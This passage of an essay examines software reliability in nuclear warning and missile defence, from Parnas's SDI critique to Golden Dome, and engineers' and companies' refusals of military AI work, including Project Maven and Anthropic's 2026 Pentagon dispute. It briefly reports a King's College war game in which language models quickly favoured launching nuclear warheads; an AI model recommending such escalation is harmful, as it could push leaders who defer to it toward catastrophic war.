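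Lin thinks an AI that combined all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 tape for a real attack. A realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack, so the AI would need other information to detect the mistake. This argument is convincing if the tape supplies all of the AI's inputs. If the designers had thought to connect the AI directly to the radars, it might have registered that they had detected nothing.

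### The opposite failure

Several of the conditions Parnas described also exist in nuclear command. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and when Borning was writing, radar detected it about halfway through its flight. Missiles from nearby submarines leave less time to respond. No exercise can reproduce the strain of a real nuclear crisis.

A government planning an attack normally wants to hide it, so its efforts to deceive the sensors are more likely to cause a missed warning than a false one. No enemy caused the false alerts of 1979 and 1980. Sabotage is still possible, and *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), a set of slides, lists interference with command systems and disinformation aimed at leaders as separate research topics.

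Parnas feared that missile defence would fail when the country needed it, whereas critics of AI in nuclear command chiefly fear that a computer will report an attack that isn't happening or help to start a war by mistake. Borning saw that SDI could fail in either way. SDI's director had suggested putting important parts under automatic control only during a crisis, which Borning called the worst possible time for an accidental activation.

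False warnings are hard to eliminate because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a nuclear attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and the warning system never misses one but gives a false alarm every ten years. Over 1,000 years it would give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so each alarm would have roughly a 1 percent chance of being real. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the system could give only one false alarm in 1,000 years. Engineers would need about 3,000 years without a false alarm to show that rate with 95 percent confidence, by the calculation used earlier for autonomous weapons.

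A warning system can assign high confidence to a false alarm. In October 1960, NORAD's computers reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty after a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when writing the specification.

Unlike SDI, warning systems run every day, so engineers discover some causes of false alarms in peacetime and can remove them. Governments can also reduce the need to act quickly, without better software. A missile shield fails if it waits, but a country with missiles hidden at sea can wait and still retaliate. Borning describes a proposal by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, to withhold authority for any nuclear response for 24 hours. Lin notes that scrapping missiles in fixed silos would remove the pressure to launch them before they are destroyed.

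### Launching, advising and filtering

Almost nobody wants AI to launch nuclear weapons. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), supports a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is better understood and proven. In the Heritage Foundation commentary *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) also says the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

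Peters does want the Pentagon to use AI, including language models, to study how a conflict might escalate. Analysts doing this in peacetime can challenge the results. AI advice during an attack is much riskier, because leaders have little time to question it and no known answer to check it against. In a war game at King's College London, many leading language models quickly favoured launching warheads. A game cannot show what a president would do with such advice, but Lin warns that people tend to defer to computers. He describes a chain of command in which AI does everything from reading the sensors to recommending a launch. A leader who approves the recommendation is technically in control, but knows only what the AI has reported.

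The case for AI is strongest in filtering warning data. Sensors produce far more data than people can sort by hand, and conventional programs have done much of the sorting for decades, so the practical choice is between those programs and AI. If AI resolves conflicting signals sooner, leaders gain minutes to think. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that better detection could reduce nuclear risk and strengthen deterrence. Engineers can also test a filter on data from peacetime rocket launches.

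Developers cannot check an AI filter against a real mass nuclear attack, so they have to train and test it for that case on simulations. A filter may also discard the detail that would have made an officer suspicious. In 1980, conflicting displays helped the officers, and a program that merged them into one picture would have removed that clue. A safer filter would flag disagreements and keep the original data available, which would meet Lin's condition that people can carry on without the AI.

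### A hypothetical missile strike

In February 2026, the use of AI in missile defence became part of a wider dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* gives two accounts of a meeting the month before.

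According to an unnamed defence official, the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile launched at the United States. The official described the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. An Anthropic spokesperson said this account was "patently false" and that the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

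If the official's account is right, the answer was poor, because there would be no time to negotiate while a missile was in flight. But both accounts are about permission, whereas Parnas asked whether anyone could know beforehand that the software would work. Anthropic's consent would not settle that question.

### Golden Dome

The Pentagon already plans to use AI in Golden Dome, the Trump administration's programme for a missile shield over the United States. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders expect AI to play a key part in command and control. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon is also looking for AI that can identify threats amid the confusion of an attack.

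Some supporters would go further. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, says Golden Dome must make decisions without human input because attacks unfold too fast (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Firing an interceptor by mistake is much less serious than firing a nuclear missile. But Borning warned that an enemy might not be able to quickly tell some defensive launches from offensive ones, and that an accidental activation could set off alerts on both sides.

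Critics of Golden Dome do not appear to cite Parnas, though some argue much as he did. Lamb and Grego (2025) write in *Golden Dome* that a comprehensive shield is almost certainly infeasible and that no American system has yet proved able to intercept even one intercontinental warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. Schroer, an engineer who began working on SDI in 1986, objects in Inkstick's *A Former Star Wars Engineer Weighs In on the Golden Dome* that the military knows the target and launch time before an intercept test and cancels the test in bad weather. An earlier blog post by Wordyard (2007) did mention Parnas, saying that the failures of the Bush administration's missile defence would not have surprised him, but it allowed that a few North Korean missiles were an easier problem than the Soviet arsenal.

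Obering (2026), in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, replies that technology has improved since the 1980s and that missile defences saved many lives in the recent Middle East war. The second point has some force, because defences that face repeated attacks can become reliable in the way Parnas described, through use and repair. But that experience comes from other weapons and other enemies, and a shield against a large nuclear attack would still have to work the first time.

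Golden Dome's first large tests at least addressed the part of missile defence that worried Parnas. They focused on software and on the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

### American and Chinese statements on human control

The United States made its broadest commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a policy statement that promises to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The word "informing" could extend the commitment beyond the launch itself to advice and warning data. France and Britain joined the United States in a similar written statement that year.

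In November 2024 China's state news agency reported that Presidents Biden and Xi had both stressed at a meeting that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This position is narrower than the American policy because it doesn't cover the information on which leaders base the decision. It is also a shared understanding rather than a treaty.

In February 2026, an unnamed senior official gave the Trump administration's position, telling the press that it was still policy to have a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The Philadelphia Inquirer took this to mean that the administration would keep the earlier pledge. The official's wording doesn't mention informing the President, but that omission from a press remark doesn't change the written policy.

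Lin doubts that countries could verify an agreement on AI in nuclear command. Satellites can see a missile silo, but inspectors would have to examine the code running on a computer, and a government could disguise the code's purpose. Each country has its own reasons to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake, but a commentary in Lawfare (2023) warned that promises of this kind depend on circumstances, and that the American military felt no need for autonomous nuclear weapons partly because it did not see its rivals building them.

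## Refusing military AI work, from Project Maven to Anthropic

Governments decide which weapons to buy and what to promise about them, but they need engineers to write the software, and engineers can refuse. In his 1987 essay *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*, Parnas explained when he thought they should refuse. He published a German version the same year under a blunter title, *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI").

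### What Parnas thought a professional owed

Stanford's *Obligations*, a teaching page on computing ethics, lists three duties that Parnas drew from the affair. Professionals are responsible for their own actions, cannot ignore moral or ethical standards, and must make sure they are solving a real problem instead of just pleasing their superiors. The third was his main reason for leaving. He could have kept advising the SDI office on its research programme and collecting his fee, but he thought no advice of his would produce the shield that Reagan had raised hopes for.

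Parnas thought it unprofessional to resign without giving reasons, so he sent the eight essays with his letter. If he had left quietly, the office would have replaced him and the public would have learned nothing. In the 1987 essay he rejected the idea that a professional must be a loyal team player who never exposes an employer's mistakes. His example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in January 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold.

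Many colleagues told Parnas that SDI money would be good for computer science whether or not the shield worked. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, an interview with Peace Magazine, Parnas (1987) recalled scientists who knew that Reagan's version of SDI wasn't real but said it was good for their laboratories. Old friends wrote to him suggesting that any way of getting more research money was legitimate.

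Parnas's first answer, in the last of his 1985 essays, was that military funding of computing research was "inefficient and ineffective". This is the weaker of his two answers, because Pentagon money had paid for much important computing, including the network that grew into the internet. His second was that anyone who took money for a shield they believed impossible was helping to deceive the people who paid for it. That argument holds however good the research is, but it applies only to scientists who shared his technical conclusion. Charles Seitz, who was undecided, could take the money honestly, and so could Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, whose case for the programme appeared alongside Parnas's case against it in *SDI: Two Views of Professional Responsibility* (1987).

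### The protest over Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with machine learning. Google supplied software and engineers for a system to detect vehicles and other objects and track their movements. After the press reported this in March 2018, Google said its technology was for "non-offensive uses only".

On 4 April the *New York Times* published a letter from Google employees asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel Project Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". The letter had more than 3,100 signatures according to the newspaper's *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and reached nearly 4,000 according to the Software Ethics Casebook. About a dozen employees resigned in May, and more than 1,000 researchers signed a letter supporting the protest. On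 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran out in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out designing or deploying AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, but said it would still work with the military.

Neither group of signatories mentioned Parnas or SDI. The employees open their letter, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* (2018) prints in full, by stating their belief that Google "should not be in the business of war". Parnas never said that of his own profession. In the 1987 interview he refused to work on nuclear weapons for any country but would not rule out working on other weapons. He described as "good" the development of more precise weapons that could hit armed forces without harming anyone else. A defender of Maven could have quoted him, since better image analysis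 might help a drone crew strike the right vehicle.

By then, though, Parnas no longer wanted contracts from the American military. He had expected to lose them all when he spoke out, and was surprised to keep them. He now thought the United States was likely to misuse "even perfectly reasonable weapons", and he wanted an international police force to control them. This view is much closer to the Google employees' position than anything in his resignation letter, but it is a judgement about American policy, on which a software engineer has no special authority.

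The employees also argued about responsibility. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. They replied that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for those tasks. In *Computers, Ethics, and Collective Violence* (1992), the psychologist Summers and the sociologist Markusen had collected similar assurances from the nuclear weapons industry. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, developed new weapons and evaluated their reliability, but pointed out that it did not manufacture them. The two scholars thought that splitting a project among many specialists can leave no one feeling responsible for the result.

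### The academics' letter

*An open letter to tell Google* (Casilli, 2018) reproduces the researchers' letter, which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control organised. The signatories objected to "signature strikes", in which the United States targets people based on behaviour seen from the air, without necessarily knowing who they are. They wrote that these problems "cannot be reduced to the accuracy of image analysis algorithms". Even a program that identified every object correctly could help to kill an innocent person.

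Their one argument about reliability was the opposite of Parnas's. They feared that commanders would come to see the software as reliable and then be tempted to drop human review. Both worries can be justified for the same program. Analysts who used it every day would find its mistakes, engineers would correct them, and the analysts would come to trust it for sorting video. The military might then let it choose targets, even though its record at sorting video would not show that it could do so reliably.

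Asaro, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, also questioned whether a global company with intimate access to billions of people's lives should use its technology to strengthen one country's military. This objection could hardly have come up in 1985, because SDI's contractors mostly sold to governments. Google had users in the countries the Pentagon was watching, and the academics feared that it would combine those users' personal data with military surveillance.

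Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who co-wrote the letter, is a link between the two disputes. She was a founding member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which staged the MIT debate on SDI. CPSR gave Parnas its Norbert Wiener Award in 1987, according to his curriculum vitae. But the letter doesn't mention CPSR, and its argument owes more to the group's broad concern with military computing than to Parnas's essays.

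The Pledge of Non-Participation is a better 1980s precedent for Maven than Parnas's resignation. Staff at Cornell and the University of Illinois circulated the petition among science and engineering departments. Several thousand faculty members, junior researchers and graduate students signed, calling SDI "ill-conceived and dangerous" and promising not to work on it. Like the Google employees, they acted together and had political as well as technical reasons. But they risked less than people who protest against their own employer, since many of them would never have applied for SDI money.

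### Refusing because the software might fail

Other people who left their jobs were closer to Parnas. In *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars--And A Good Job*, Richard Ruquist (1988) described resigning from a major SDI contractor in February 1987 to be free to criticise the programme. He had been an enthusiast for missile defence before SDI existed, but scores of analyses convinced him that a defensive system in space would be a terrible mistake.

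Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Dublin, left in 2018 because of Maven. Her job was to keep large computer systems running, and Google had asked her to help prepare its systems for the project's classified data. She objected to the project's purpose, because she felt that her work would make her part of a chain that ended in people's deaths. Her argument about reliability came later and concerned autonomous weapons. She warned in 2019 that such a weapon might meet weather its programmers had not allowed for, or mistake armed men hunting for food for insurgents, and that the only real test would be to use it in combat. Parnas had said much the same of SDI. Nolan didn't make the comparison herself, but she had good grounds for it, since engineers in her line of work regularly see systems that passed their tests go wrong in use.

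If testing improved enough, her second argument would no longer apply but her first would, because Maven's software could work perfectly and still lead to deaths she wanted no part in.

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 was narrower than either. The company already had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models ran on classified networks. The defence software company Palantir had built Claude into Maven's software, so Anthropic was helping to supply the programme that Google had left. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

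Anthropic gave different reasons for refusing mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to run them, and said the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered soldiers and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Amodei did not cite Parnas, but like Parnas, he supported defence work in general while refusing a task for which he thought the software unfit.

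Parnas argued that SDI could never be reliable enough, because its problem came from the conditions of its use, which better programmers could not change. Amodei said only that current models were not ready yet, and models will improve. In the statement, he doesn't explain how anyone would find out that a model had become reliable enough. Without that, his objection has no definite end point, and a company eager for the business could declare the problem solved with its next release. Parnas would have wanted to know what the test was, who ran it, and whether an enemy had helped to design it.

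Anthropic was also judging its own product. A seller who says a product isn't good enough for a lucrative use is more credible than one who says it is, and Anthropic knew more about Claude's faults than its customer did. But a reputation for caution has commercial value for Anthropic, whereas Parnas had nothing to sell and gave up a consultant's fee.

### Whether someone else does the work

The most common argument against refusing is that another person or company will do the job. Summers and Markusen list it among the rationalisations people adopt after they have accepted work that conflicts with their values. It may be a rationalisation, but it is often true. The protest ended Google's work on Maven, but the Pentagon continued the programme and Palantir took on much of the work, winning a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven's software in 2024. Google's promise not to build weapons,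 made after the protest, lasted less than seven years before the company removed it from its AI principles in February 2025.

More than 560 Google employees have since signed another letter to Pichai, asking the company to refuse all classified military work. According to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, the company was reportedly close to a deal covering its Gemini model, and the signatories warned that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. Secrecy raises a problem of reliability as well as conscience, because engineers may not know how a customer uses their model and can't correct failures they don't hear about.

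Anthropic's replacement came even sooner. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. The second condition is looser than Anthropic's, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets.

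Whether a refusal matters once another supplier takes the work depends on the reason for refusing. People who object to drone strikes achieve little if a competitor supplies the same software a year later, apart from not taking part themselves and perhaps causing some delay. But if they object that the software can't be trusted, changing suppliers doesn't make it trustworthy, and the refusal can still warn the buyer and the public. Parnas's resignation did this well because he published reasons that other experts could check. A refusal with only a sentence or two of technical explanation is a weaker warning, and Amodei's statement gave engineers little to examine.

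Google employees responded to the point that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part in the project. They wrote that Google's history and its direct reach into billions of lives set it apart, and that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". Even if others would do the work, the employees held themselves responsible for their own part, which was the first of Parnas's three duties.

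Parnas was sceptical that protest got results. In the Peace Magazine interview he complained that peace campaigners measured progress by the size of their demonstrations rather than by changes in election results or government policy. Speaking of nuclear-free zones, he said that after a symbolic gesture "a lot of people think you have accomplished something and relax". The remark also fits Google's principles well.

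### Who should decide

Another objection is that elected governments should settle defence policy and engineers have no mandate to overrule them. Summers and Markusen, using the philosopher Deborah Johnson's term, call this the "guns for hire" doctrine. They reply that it ignores the expertise of the people doing the work, and that governments don't always give the public objective information.

Parnas believed in representative democracy and wanted people to change defence policy by voting for different representatives. His resignation was consistent with that belief because it left the government's power intact and gave voters a technical judgement that the SDI office was unlikely to publicise. Democracy hardly required him to keep advising a programme he thought fraudulent.

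A company with one of the few leading AI models has more power than a consultant. If it can decide which lawful missions the military may carry out, it has some of the power of a government without being elected. The Pentagon made roughly this complaint about Anthropic. The complaint has some merit on surveillance, where the company was making a political judgement, but less on weapons, since a manufacturer may surely say what its product can't safely do. The Pentagon also bought elsewhere within a day, which suggests that Anthropic had no veto.

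Besides taking its business to a competitor, the government applied a supply-chain label that officials normally reserve for companies they suspect of exposing the military to foreign sabotage. The label threatened Anthropic's sales to other defence contractors, and the company sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Such penalties would make other companies hesitate to admit that their software is unfit for a weapon, even though the military needs that information.

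### Leaving or staying

Refusal also deprives military projects of expertise. Parnas knew the value of staying, because he had once done so successfully. In the early 1970s the Navy asked him to review a new computer design, which he found "incredibly inept". He worked with scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory to defeat it, against opposition from contractors and civil servants whose careers depended on it. Convincing the senior officers took several years.

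Parnas had less reason to expect the same result with SDI. In the Navy case, he had allies inside the organisation, and officers could cancel the project without embarrassing a president. His colleagues on the SDI panel mostly wanted to find a better design, and they went on to reject the contractors' designs without him. The government therefore lost little expertise when he left, but his departure started a public argument.

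The Maven resignations are harder to assess. Losing a dozen people made almost no difference to the technical ability of a company the size of Google, but some of them had been willing to object from inside, and the later letter shows that such people still had work to do there. Anthropic tried to avoid the choice by continuing its other defence work and offering research on the use it refused. The Pentagon responded by pushing the company out altogether. Anthropic lost much of the influence it had hoped to keep, and could have kept it only by giving up the exceptions.

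### A rule for the profession

Individual refusals depend on people having the courage or financial security to make them. In 2015 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, urged AI's professional societies to debate autonomous weapons and vote on a collective position, as biologists and chemists had taken positions on biological and chemical weapons. A society could then write the result into its code of conduct, and engineers who refused such work could cite a rule rather than only their own conscience.

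Jack Ruina was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (1987) he warned against pressing colleagues about which research to do and whose money to accept. Academics judge one another's work, and he feared that political disapproval would influence those judgements. A code would at least make the pressure open and let members vote on it, but it would also bind those who voted against it, including anyone who agreed with Ronald Arkin that autonomous weapons might save civilians.

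A professional rule on military work would be hard to word. According to Stanford's summary, an older code of the Association for Computing Machinery told members to accept only "reasonable assignments" and to consider the general welfare of mankind. Parnas and Cohen could both have signed that in good conscience. A ban on all warfare technology, which the Google employees wanted from their company, would have excluded Parnas because of his years of work on the A-7. A rule against autonomous weapons would have barred the use that Anthropic refused, but it would have let Google's engineers work on Maven, where human analysts were supposed to review what the software found.
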